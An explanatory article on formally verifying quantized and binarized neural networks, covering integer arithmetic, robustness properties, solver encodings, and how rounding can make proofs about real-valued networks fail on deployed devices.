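# Formal verification of quantized and binarized neural networks

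## Low-precision networks and what it means to verify them

Formal verification of quantized neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves when it computes with low-precision integers. A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds a stored constant called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a large network with such weights needs more memory, power and time than a small embedded computer has available. Engineers therefore often convert the network to integers of a few bits before they deploy it, a process called quantization. Quantization is routine in industry. For example, Tesla designed its Autopilot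 Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, 2020).

A quantized neural network (QNN) is one whose weights and neuron outputs are integers of a few bits, usually 4 to 8. A binarized neural network (BNN) is the extreme case, in which both are restricted to +1 and −1. Verifying a network means finding either a proof that covers every input in some set or a counterexample, whereas testing only looks for wrong answers on the inputs that are run. Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, and a proof about that network can fail for the integer version on the device.

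### From real numbers to small integers

Popular deep learning software such as PyTorch quantizes a real value r with the help of two constants, a scale s and a zero point z. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe the rule, which amounts to

q = clamp(round(r/s + z)).

Dividing by s expresses r in steps of size s. Adding z shifts the result so that the real value 0 maps to the integer z. Rounding picks the nearest integer, and clamping replaces any integer outside the available range with the nearest endpoint, which is 0 or 255 for unsigned 8-bit integers. The stored integer q represents the real value s(q − z).

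With s = 0.02 and z = 50, unsigned 8-bit integers can represent values from −1 to 4.1. The real value 0.333 becomes 16.65 + 50 = 66.65, which rounds to 67 and represents 0.34. The real value 5 becomes 300, which does not fit, so the device clamps it to 255 and treats the value as 4.1 from then on. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, but clamping has no such limit and can be the larger source of error if the scale is poorly chosen.

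Much of the verification literature uses a simpler scheme, fixed-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number is an integer read as a multiple of a fixed fraction. This is the general rule with z = 0 and s a power of two, such as 1/4 or 1/16. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines the signed numbers with b bits, f of them fractional, as all n/2^f where n is an integer from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. With four bits, two of them fractional, the integers run from −8 to 7 and represent −2 to 1.75 in steps of 1/4. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1.2345. Multiplying it by 4 gives 4.938, which rounds to 5 and represents 1.25. A value of 3 would give 12, which is clamped to 7 and represents 1.75. At a fixed width, each additional fractional bit halves both the step and the range.

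The restriction to powers of two is convenient for hardware and for proofs, because rescaling becomes a shift of binary digits. However, Huang and colleagues point out that earlier verifiers for multi-bit networks could not directly handle the general scheme that deep learning frameworks use, so a method that works on fixed-point networks does not automatically apply to a model exported from PyTorch.

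Papers also differ in how much of the network they quantize. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) calls a network partially quantized if only its weights are low-precision, and fully quantized if the neuron outputs are too. Partial quantization saves memory, but the device still computes in floating point. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies partially quantized networks, in which the device stores 4- or 8-bit parameters and multiplies each by its scale before use. In the paper's 4-bit example, one layer has a scale of 1/7, so the weight 0.8 is stored as the integer 6 and used as 6/7, about 0.857. Only full quantization allows the whole computation to run on integers, and it adds rounding at every layer, whereas the weights are rounded only once.

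*A simple approach for quantizing neural networks* (2022) describes two ways to quantize a network. Post-training quantization takes a trained network and replaces its weights with values from a small discrete set. Quantization-aware training restricts the weights to such a set during training, so that training can compensate for the lost precision. This is difficult because rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and gives the training algorithm no direction. The common remedy is to round when computing the output but, when computing derivatives, to treat rounding as if it left values unchanged. In *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016), Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues trained networks with weights and neuron outputs of as little as one bit. According to the QVIP paper, quantization-aware training can produce more accurate networks than post-training quantization. The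 method for verifying the integer network is the same in both cases, since the proof needs only the final integers and constants.

### What one integer layer computes

The integer version of a layer follows from the real-valued one by substitution. Suppose a neuron's real output r₃ is a sum of products of weights r₁ and inputs r₂. Writing each real value as s(q − z), with its own scale and zero point, and solving for the output integer gives

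q₃ = z₃ + (s₁s₂/s₃) · Σ (q₁ − z₁)(q₂ − z₂).

Every term in the sum is an integer. The factor s₁s₂/s₃ is a constant that the software fixes when it quantizes the network. The last step is to fit the result into a few bits again.

A device therefore first multiplies inputs by weights and sums the products in a register much wider than the stored values, typically 32 bits. The extra width is necessary because, with unsigned 8-bit inputs and signed 8-bit weights, one product can reach a magnitude of 32,640, and the sum for a neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, can reach about 25.6 million. The device then rescales the sum by the constant factor, adds the zero point and a suitably converted bias, rounds to an integer, and clamps the integer to the output range. ReLU adds almost no computation. Since the integer z represents zero, ReLU takes the larger of q and z, and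 the software can merge this into the clamping step by raising the lower end of the range to z. In fixed-point networks, that lower end is 0.

Each neuron thus computes its sum exactly and rounds only the result. The next layer multiplies these rounding errors by its own weights. Clamping also puts an upper limit on the output, which an ordinary ReLU does not have. A quantized neuron's output, as a function of its real-valued sum, is constant at both ends and rises in steps between them, where the real-valued neuron's output rises linearly.

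### A network small enough to compute by hand

The QVIP paper's running example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. All values have six bits, four of them fractional, so each integer represents a number of sixteenths. The inputs and neuron outputs are unsigned and run from 0 to 63.

Multiplying the real input (0.616, 0.114) by 16 gives (9.856, 1.824), which rounds to (10, 2). The first hidden neuron has weights 9 and −20, so its sum is 9·10 − 20·2 = 50. A product of two numbers in sixteenths is in 256ths, so the network divides the sum by 16 to get back to sixteenths. The result is 50/16 = 3.125, which rounds to 3. The other hidden neuron has weights 24 and 17 and gives (240 + 34)/16 = 17.125, which rounds to 17.

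The output layer repeats the procedure on (3, 17). Weights 12 and 5 give (36 + 85)/16 = 7.5625, which rounds to 8, and weights 13 and 7 give (39 + 119)/16 = 9.875, which rounds to 10. (The paper's later list of constraints appears to have 10 in place of the weight 5. That would produce an output of 13, so 5 is the value consistent with the paper's stated result.)

| Stage | Real-valued network | Stored integers | What the integers stand for |
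|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.616, 0.114 | 10, 2 | 0.625, 0.125 |
| Hidden layer | 0.217, 1.051 | 3, 17 | 0.1875, 1.0625 |
| Output | 0.499, 0.640 | 8, 10 | 0.5, 0.625 |

Both networks choose the class with the larger output, and here they choose the same one. Errors can shrink as well as grow from layer to layer. The first hidden neuron is off by 0.03, nearly half a step, but the first output is off by less than 0.001 because errors of opposite sign happen to cancel. The second output is off by about 0.015.

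A verifier has to model exactly how the device rounds. A processor can divide by 16 by dropping the last four binary digits, which always rounds down unless a correction is added. On the same input, a device without that correction would still compute (3, 17) in the hidden layer but would output (7, 9). Bit-exact verification models every rounding and clamping step as the device performs it. Henzinger and colleagues use the term "interpretations" to explain that the same weights define different functions under real arithmetic, 32-bit floating point and k-bit integers, so a claim about correctness has no definite meaning unless it specifies which function it is about.

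### Binarized networks

Binarized networks (BNNs) follow the same general plan, but their special structure has its own vocabulary. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a BNN as a chain of internal blocks followed by an output block. Every block takes a list of +1s and −1s as input.

An internal block has three layers. A linear layer computes, for each neuron, the sum of products of inputs and weights plus a bias b. Since all inputs and weights are +1 or −1, the sum of products is the number of positions where input and weight agree minus the number where they differ. Batch normalization then recentres and rescales the result y to α(y − μ)/σ + γ, where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation, α and γ are learned, and all four are fixed once training ends. The last layer takes the sign, giving +1 if the value is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The output block applies a linear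 layer and then picks the class with the largest value, or the first of these if there is a tie.

For instance, a neuron with inputs (+1, −1, +1) and weights (+1, +1, −1) has one agreement and two differences, so its sum is −1. With a bias of 0.5, the linear layer gives −0.5. If μ = −1, σ = 1, α = 2 and γ = −0.5, batch normalization turns this into 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the neuron outputs +1. The biases and batch normalization constants in a BNN are real numbers, but each block passes a string of bits to the next, so Boolean methods can be applied. In networks with more bits, software usually folds batch normalization into the weights and bias of the neighbouring layer before deployment, which is possible because batch normalization is linear once its constants are fixed.

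### What there is to prove

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The goal is to prove that every input satisfying the first condition produces an output satisfying the second. Most work on quantized networks concerns one such property, local robustness. A network is locally robust around a given input if it assigns the same class to every input within a given radius. An input within that radius that gets a different class from the original is an adversarial example.

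For networks with several bits, the region usually contains all inputs whose coordinates each differ from the centre's by at most the radius, counted in integer steps. For BNNs with binary inputs, the natural measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. Both regions are finite but can be too large to check exhaustively. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can change by at most one step in either direction, the region contains up to 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits.

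The small network above assigns (10, 2) to the second class, because its second output, 10, is larger than its first, 8. At radius 4, the first input ranges from 6 to 14 and the second from 0 to 6 (it cannot go below 0), which makes 63 inputs. Interval analysis, the method of proof that needs the least computation, computes a guaranteed lower and upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. It puts the hidden neurons in the ranges 0 to 8 and 9 to 27, and the outputs in 3 to 14 and 4 to 18. The output ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot rule out that the first output is at least as large as the second for some input.

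Yet the property is true, and a slightly better argument proves it. If the hidden values are h₁ and h₂, the second output exceeds the first by (h₁ + 2h₂)/16 before rounding. Since h₂ is at least 9 throughout the region, the gap is at least 18/16, and two numbers more than 1 apart cannot round to the same integer. Interval analysis failed to prove the property because it bounded each output separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same hidden neurons.

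A larger region, of radius 8 around the centre, contains the adversarial example (2, 0). This input gives hidden values (1, 3) and outputs of 27/16 and 34/16 before rounding, so the second output is larger. Rounding alone causes the misclassification, because both outputs become 2 and the network resolves ties in favour of the first class.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Interval analysis is sound provided that its bounds account for rounding and clamping, but it is incomplete, as the region of radius 4 shows. Exact methods are both sound and complete, but the time they need is a serious limitation, and an exact solver that reaches its time limit leaves the question open, just as an inconclusive interval does. Searching for adversarial examples by trial is neither sound nor complete in this sense,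 although any example it finds proves that the property is false.

A yes-or-no answer is sometimes too coarse. In the BDD4BNN paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a local robustness check will almost surely find some adversarial input, so the number of such inputs is more informative than whether one exists. Quantitative robustness is this number, or the fraction of the input region that these inputs make up.

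### The solvers

Exact verifiers usually state the opposite of the property, that some input in the region gets a different class, and pass this statement to a general-purpose solver. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust. The methods differ mainly in the language they use for this statement.

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula, which suits BNNs. An SMT solver also accepts formulas with arithmetic or bit-vectors, the fixed-length strings of bits that processors operate on, so it can represent a multi-bit network's integer computation almost directly. Integer linear programming (ILP) searches for integers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also allows real-valued variables. Neither ILP nor MILP has built-in rounding or clamping, so the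 verifier must express both through additional variables and inequalities.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function. Each node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for each of its two values, and every path ends in "true" or "false". Building the graph can take a lot of time and memory, but counting the inputs that lead to "true" is then quick, which makes BDDs attractive for quantitative questions.

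The exact methods also use interval analysis as a first step. If it shows that a neuron always clamps to 0 in the region, the solver can treat that neuron as a constant.

### Who does this work

The field is small, and a few groups have done much of the work. Fu Song's group at ShanghaiTech University developed BDD4BNN and QVIP. Song worked at ShanghaiTech from 2016 to 2023 and is now a research professor at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The QEBVerif paper lists both institutions. Yedi Zhang, the first author of the BDD4BNN, QVIP and QEBVerif papers, completed a doctorate under Song. The 2025 paper on bit-flip attacks, which Zhang and Song co-wrote, lists Zhang's affiliation as the National University of Singapore.

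Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Mirco Giacobbe of IST Austria, the last also at Oxford, did early work on bit-exact verification for networks with several bits. They set out the problem in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), and Henzinger and Lechner continued with Đorđe Žikelić. Clark Barrett's group at Stanford came to the subject from verifying real-valued networks. Huang and colleagues, including Barrett and Zhang, built part of their method into Marabou, an existing verifier for such networks. Mistry, Saha and Biswas proposed a mixed-integer approach in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized DNNs* (2022). Saha and Biswas work at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, and Mistry works at GitHub.

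## Why a proof about the real-valued network can fail after deployment

Henzinger and colleagues note that verifiers for real-valued networks assume the rounding errors of 32-bit floating point are negligible. Rounding errors are not negligible with integers of only a few bits, and several steps of the computation can change the predicted class.

### Sources of mismatch

A classifier with one positive input x and two classes is enough to show most of the ways such a proof can fail. Class A scores 0.40x, class B scores 0.35x, and a tie goes to B because B comes first in the list. Over the real numbers, A wins for every x. Now suppose the software rounds the two weights to some number of fractional bits and leaves everything else exact.

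| Fractional bits | Step | 0.40 becomes | 0.35 becomes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | B (tie) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | B (tie) |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.375 | 0.375 | B (tie) |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.40625 | 0.34375 | A |

With one, three or four fractional bits, the network assigns every input to B, so the property fails everywhere. With two, it holds. The two weights round to different values only if a midpoint between neighbouring representable values lies between them. With two fractional bits, the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.5 is 0.375, which lies between the weights. With three, 0.375 is itself representable, and both weights round to it. From five bits on, the weights always round to different values because the step is at most 1/32, which is smaller than the gap of 0.05 between them.

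Accurate weights do not help if the device then rounds the neuron outputs too coarsely. With five fractional bits, the weights are 13/32 and 11/32. For x = 2/32, the scores are about 0.81 and 0.69 of a step. Both round to one step, and the tie again goes to B. The error from rounding a weight shrinks in proportion to x, as A's lead does. Rounding an output can add an error of up to half a step regardless of x, so for small inputs this error can exceed A's lead.

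Clamping causes errors at the other end of the range. If the scores are unsigned 6-bit numbers with five fractional bits, they cannot exceed 63/32, about 1.97. An input of 6 produces scores of 2.44 and 2.06, but clamping reduces both to 1.97, and the tie goes to B. At the same total width, another fractional bit would make clamping start at lower scores.

All of these failures are ties. In a real-valued network, ties usually occur only on a thin boundary between classes, so how a paper treats them makes little difference. Quantized scores take few values, so ties are common and their treatment can determine whether the property holds. In the QVIP paper, Zhang and colleagues give a tie to the first class in the list. Giacobbe and colleagues use their solver to check only whether another class can score higher than the original one, so a tie counts as robust. By that criterion, the two-class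 network would keep its property at every precision in the table.

The order of additions can change the result in floating point, which rounds after each addition, but not in integer arithmetic, which is exact. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In 64-bit floating point with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, computed from left to right, is 0 because the format cannot represent 2^53 + 1, whereas 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1.

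### More bits do not steadily restore a property

The table above shows the effect of rounding only the weights. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network that isolates the rounding of neuron outputs. Its weights and biases are all multiples of 1/2, so quantization leaves them unchanged. One path through the network halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies the difference by 3/2. After each multiplication, the device drops the digits that do not fit.

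For the input 3/2, the exact values along this path are 3/4, 1/4 and 3/8. Three fractional bits represent all of them exactly, so the output is 3/8. With two bits, the last value rounds down to give an output of 1/4. With one bit, the first value rounds down to 1/2, so the subtraction gives 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the last step gives 3/4, which rounds down to an output of 1/2. The one-bit version has the largest output even though every step rounds down, because the subtraction turns a downward error into an upward one.

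A second output represents the competing class. Around the input 3/2, the network with two fractional bits has an adversarial example, while the versions with one and three bits are robust. Around 9/2, the pattern is reversed. Adding a bit can therefore either create or remove adversarial examples, so a result proved at one precision may not hold at a higher or lower one.

To find out how often this happens in a trained network, Giacobbe and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their classifier had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs, 890 neurons in all. They trained it in floating point and then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, two to six of them fractional, always leaving the input pixels at 8 bits. They took the first 300 test images, with a radius of one grey level for the first 200 and two for the rest. A verifier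 called Reluplex checked the real-valued network, and a bit-vector solver checked the quantized ones exactly. For 56 images at least one check ran out of time. The remaining 244 gave these results:

| Bits | Classified correctly | Robust | Only the real-valued network robust | Only the quantized network robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
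| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The fourth column counts the images for which a correct proof about the real-valued network would give false assurance. At 6 bits there are 61 of them. Most are plain errors that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal, rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense. In a 2019 preprint with the same figures, Giacobbe and colleagues count a misclassified image as not robust. The 6-bit network misclassifies 65 of the 244 images before any perturbation, and only nine more fail because of one, so at least 52 of the 61 are plain errors. On the full test set, the preprint reports accuracy of 77.39% at 6 bits and 28.39% at 5, against 94.67% in floating point, and few engineers would deploy either quantized version.

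The 7- and 8-bit cases are more worrying because the quantized network looks usable, yet the real-valued verdict is wrong in the dangerous direction for 16 and 7 images, respectively. At 9 and 10 bits, it is wrong for one image in each direction, or 0.8% of the sample. That is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a proof can't treat the two networks as interchangeable.

A real-valued verifier can also correctly identify an image as vulnerable but produce an adversarial example that does not work on the device. This happened for 6% of the vulnerable images at 7 bits and 20% at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues interpret this as a sign that higher precision requires more precisely targeted adversarial examples, but the percentages correspond to about one image and four images.

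In this experiment the overall share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose, but individual images could lose robustness. Some were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 and robust at 8. In one case from the preprint, the floating-point and 8-bit networks classify a perturbed digit as a 0, while the 7-bit and 9-bit networks classify it as a 5.

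Attacking the quantized network directly takes less computation than verifying it, but it does not replace a proof. The gradient-based attack that Giacobbe and colleagues tried missed two to four of the vulnerable images at each width from 6 to 9 bits, and none at 10 bits.

### Robustness before and after quantization

All of these networks were trained in floating point and quantized afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used QVIP on networks produced by quantization-aware training, with 858 to 894 neurons and parameters of 4 to 10 bits. Accuracy was similar across bit widths, but robustness rose substantially with more bits. They compare this with the earlier non-monotonicity result, but the two findings are compatible. The rise in robustness is a trend over many inputs, and the share of robust images also rose in the earlier experiment, while non-monotonicity concerns what happens to a particular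 input when the precision changes. Quantization-aware training also adapts the weights to a particular bit width, so networks of different widths are no longer the same network rounded to different precisions.

QVIP's result has an awkward practical consequence. After post-training quantization, a poor accuracy score gave warning of most of the failures at 6 bits. If accuracy barely changes while robustness does, that warning disappears. The preprint by Giacobbe and colleagues shows how well training can hide the loss of precision: a convolutional network of 2,238 neurons, trained for 6 bits, classified 98.47% of test images correctly, against 98.56% for the floating-point version. Of 198 correctly classified images at radius 1, the solver found adversarial examples for three and ran out of time on two. (This network also had a different architecture from the 890-neuron one, so training does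 not account for the whole improvement.)

Huang and colleagues compared four MNIST networks before and after PyTorch's default quantization, using their tool EQV for the quantized versions. The real-valued networks resisted more perturbations below a certain radius, and the quantized ones resisted more above it. This suggests that quantization can make a network more robust, which could happen because rounding can erase a small perturbation before it reaches the next layer.

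The evidence for it is weak, though, because the comparison counts an image as resistant if the verifier either proves it robust or runs out of time. Quantized networks produced more timeouts, so this rule favours them. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at radius 12 and with 30 minutes per image, EQV proved 36% of images robust, found adversarial examples for 27% and left 37% undecided, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 36% to 73%. An advantage at large radii, where timeouts are frequent, may therefore be partly or wholly due to the solver's time limit.

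### Floating point has the same problem

Leaving the network in 32-bit floating point makes the rounding errors far smaller, but the proof can still fail on the device. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made the first systematic attempt to use these errors to refute verified claims. They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle but relies on a commercial MILP solver that also computes in floating point. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ran them with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch.

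The search first darkens an image until the verifier only just accepts it as robust, so that a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make the verifier reject it. It then uses the verifier to find the input in the verified region where the correct class has the smallest lead. Finally, it adds random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that input, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and keeps those that reduce the lead. If the implementation misclassifies the resulting input, that input is an adversarial example inside a region that the verifier certified as free of them.

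Jia and Rinard succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. An implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less numerically accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeds near the edge of what the verifier accepts, not how often a verifier is wrong about an ordinary photograph. But a proof is supposed to hold even when an adversary chooses the input, and in these 82 cases it did not.

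To account for their own rounding errors, several verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the exact real-valued output always lies within them. Szász and colleagues show that this is not enough, because the deployed device does not compute the exact output either. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network over the real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns every output that the deployed network can produce. One input can have several such outputs, because a parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

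To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues added backdoors to an MNIST network that were triggered by the numerical precision or the order of summation rather than by the image. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when processing one image at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. A model can therefore be built to behave well at full precision and badly at reduced precision, as they demonstrated for floating-point formats.

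They then ran eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the easiest backdoor based on summation order, but none detected the hardest one based on order or the one based on precision. The precision backdoor activated in at least one of the environments tried, while the hardest order-based backdoor activated in none, so the latter is a failure of the proofs but not an observed failure of a deployment.

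Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis gives sound bounds on the deployed output of a floating-point network if the analysis uses the device's precision, rounding and order of additions, and if that order is fixed. If the order is unknown or varies, the device can produce an output outside the bounds. They conjecture that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is intractable in general. A more recent theoretical paper, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, also includes the arithmetic in the verification problem, defining fixed-point and floating-point networks within one framework, each with an explicit rounding mode. Integer networks are easier to verify in one respect, because the order of additions does not affect their results.

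### When a margin protects the proof

These differences may seem too small to matter. At 10 bits, the verdicts differed for two of 244 images, and the floating-point search needed inputs on a decision boundary. Small rounding errors should not change the classification when the correct class leads by a wide margin.

That reply is right if two quantities are known: the smallest lead of the correct class anywhere in the input region, and a proven limit D on how far quantization can move any score there. Quantization can bring two scores closer by at most 2D, so a lead greater than 2D guarantees the same class on the device. Henzinger and colleagues write that verifying the real-valued network yields no formal guarantee about the quantized one. This is correct if the only result is "robust", which requires only a positive lead, but too strong if the lead and D are also known.

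In the two-class example with five fractional bits, rounding changes each weight by at most 1/64. This can reduce A's lead of 0.05x by at most x/32, so the proof still holds for every positive x. If the device also rounds the scores, the lead can shrink by a further 1/32, and the same argument works only for x above about 1.7. A still wins for every x above 0.5 until clamping intervenes, because the weights happen to round in A's favour. A failed margin argument therefore does not show that the property is false. Clamping can erase even a large lead. With the 6-bit scores described earlier, both classes reach the upper limit once x exceeds about 5.7, so their scores tie even though A leads in the real-valued network.

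The correct class can lead by a wide margin at the centre of the region and by very little elsewhere in it, and the search by Jia and Rinard exploits this. They also reject two informal safety margins. One is to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. The extra radius doesn't measure how close the scores are, so a network whose class scores differ by a billionth throughout the region passes at both radii. The other is to require a minimum difference between scores. Whoever supplies the network can multiply its final scores by ten million, which makes a tiny difference look large but enlarges the numerical error along with it. Both precautions may well work for a network that nobody has tampered with, but neither is a proof, and the backdoors of Szász and colleagues show that the error is not small in every network.

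Quantization can also break properties that don't involve a class boundary. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores out of 100, and computed the largest difference in prediction between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, with no consistent trend. A guarantee that gender never changes the prediction by more than 16 points would hold at 8 bits and fail at 7, even though the 7-bit network had the lowest average error of the five.

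Jia and Rinard also suggest building the margin into the arithmetic. They restrict neuron outputs to multiples of a constant s₀ and weights to multiples of s₁, so every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the floating-point error is at most E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, regardless of the order of additions. This form of quantization lets the verifier analyze the same function that the device computes. They cite binarized networks as an extreme case for which sound and complete verifiers already existed.

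## Turning binarized networks into Boolean constraints

A binarized neuron counts the inputs that agree with their weights and outputs +1 when there are enough of them. A Boolean formula can express this condition exactly. Two 2017 papers independently used this fact to translate whole networks into formulas for a SAT solver: *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues) and *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues).

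### From a neuron to a count

Suppose a neuron has n inputs, k of which agree with their weights. The other n − k disagree, so the sum of products is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. After the bias and batch normalization, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

α(2k − n + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

The standard deviation σ is positive. If α is positive too, solving for k gives

k ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α).

Since k is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up doesn't change the condition. The rounded value is the neuron's threshold, the minimum number of agreements it needs.

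Zhang and colleagues' BDD4BNN paper also gives the other two cases. If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when k is at most the expression above. Equivalently, there must be at least ½(n − μ + b + γσ/α) disagreements, again rounded up. If α is zero, the inputs have no effect, and the neuron always outputs +1 if γ is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

Let the Boolean variable x₁ be true when the first input is +1, and likewise for the other inputs. An input agrees with a weight of +1 when its variable is true, and with a weight of −1 when its variable is false. Each agreement is therefore a literal (a variable or its negation), and the neuron is a cardinality constraint, which requires at least a certain number of these literals to be true.

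For a neuron with weights (+1, −1, +1), b = 0, α = σ = 1, μ = 0.5 and γ = 0, the formula gives ½(3 + 0.5) = 1.75, which rounds up to 2. The neuron therefore outputs +1 when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. This matches the original arithmetic, in which the weighted sum minus μ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when exactly two are true and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 when only one is.

Any μ greater than −1 and at most 1 would have produced the same constraint. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a neuron with the same weights but α = 0.1, μ = 1 and γ = 0.1, and its constraint is also "at least two". The real-valued constants affect the constraint only by setting one integer. A device that stores this integer and compares it with the count has no rounding error that a proof could miss, but a device that runs batch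 normalization in floating point could still err when the normalized value is extremely close to zero.

The output layer needs one constraint for each ordered pair of classes. Suppose the network compares class A with class B. Any input that has the same weight for both classes adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Let m be the number of inputs whose weights differ, and k the number of those that agree with A's weight. A's lead is then 4k − 2m + b_A − b_B, so A scores at least as high as B when

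k ≥ m/2 + (b_B − b_A)/4.

If B comes earlier in the list, B wins ties, so A needs one more agreement whenever the right-hand side is a whole number. If the biases are zero and the weights are (+1, −1, +1) for the first class and (+1, +1, −1) for the second, the first input cancels, and the first class wins if not-x₂ or x₃ is true. A network with ten classes has 90 of these constraints, nine for each class. It outputs a class exactly when all nine of that class's constraints hold.

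### From a count to a formula

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. Six clauses completely describe the three-input neuron, with y as its output. One of them is "y or not-x₁ or x₂", which forces y to be true when x₁ is true and x₂ is false.

Writing out clauses this way is infeasible for larger neurons. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 would need more than 10^234 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead used a sequential counter, a grid of extra variables that record a running total. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if r(i−1, j) is true, or if literal i and r(i−1, j−1) are both true. For the input (+1, +1, +1), the literals of the three-input neuron are true, false and true. After two literals the total is one, so r(2, 1) is true and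 r(2, 2) is false. The third literal makes r(3, 2) true, and the neuron outputs +1.

The counter has roughly as many variables as the number of inputs times the threshold, or about 307,000 for the neuron with 784 inputs. It is often smaller in a robustness check, because many input bits can't change within the region and the verifier can treat them as constants.

The complete formula for local robustness requires that every pixel stays within the radius and remains a valid grey level, that every neuron satisfies its constraint, and that the output differs from the correct class. The translation is exact, so it also works for other properties. For example, two networks are equivalent if the solver can find no input on which their outputs differ.

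Modern SAT solvers pick a variable, guess its value and work out what follows. If the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies the ones responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. For the three-input neuron, if y is true and x₁ is false, then x₂ must be false and x₃ must be true. If y is still unknown, a false x₁ implies nothing. In the 2020 paper, Narodytska and colleagues identify this as a major obstacle because most of the constraints in a network's formula define neuron outputs that the solver does not yet know, so it can make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction. Cheng and colleagues proved that verifying a BNN is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

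### The first results

The networks that Narodytska and colleagues verified in 2017 had 500 hidden neurons in four blocks. Two extra layers first turned each grey pixel into a single bit, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The MNIST network classified 95.7% of test images correctly. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With a limit of five minutes per image and a radius of one grey level, a SAT solver settled 180 of 200 MNIST images, while an integer-programming solver settled 130 using the corresponding linear constraints.

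Settling an image can mean finding an adversarial example, so these counts say little about how many proofs succeeded. The paper reports the number of proofs for a harder version of MNIST with photographic backgrounds, on which the network was 70% accurate:

| Radius (grey levels) | Settled, of 200 | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 138 |
| 3 | 107 | 20 |
| 5 | 104 | 3 |

At the two larger radii, most of the settled cases were adversarial examples, and nearly half of the images remained undecided.

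Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the formula after the first block. One solver proposes an output for that block, and another checks whether the rest of the network can misclassify it. If misclassification is impossible, the second solver extracts the output bits responsible and rules out every proposal that shares them. This was usually faster, and it settled slightly more images on two of the three datasets at most of the radii tested, but fewer on ordinary MNIST.

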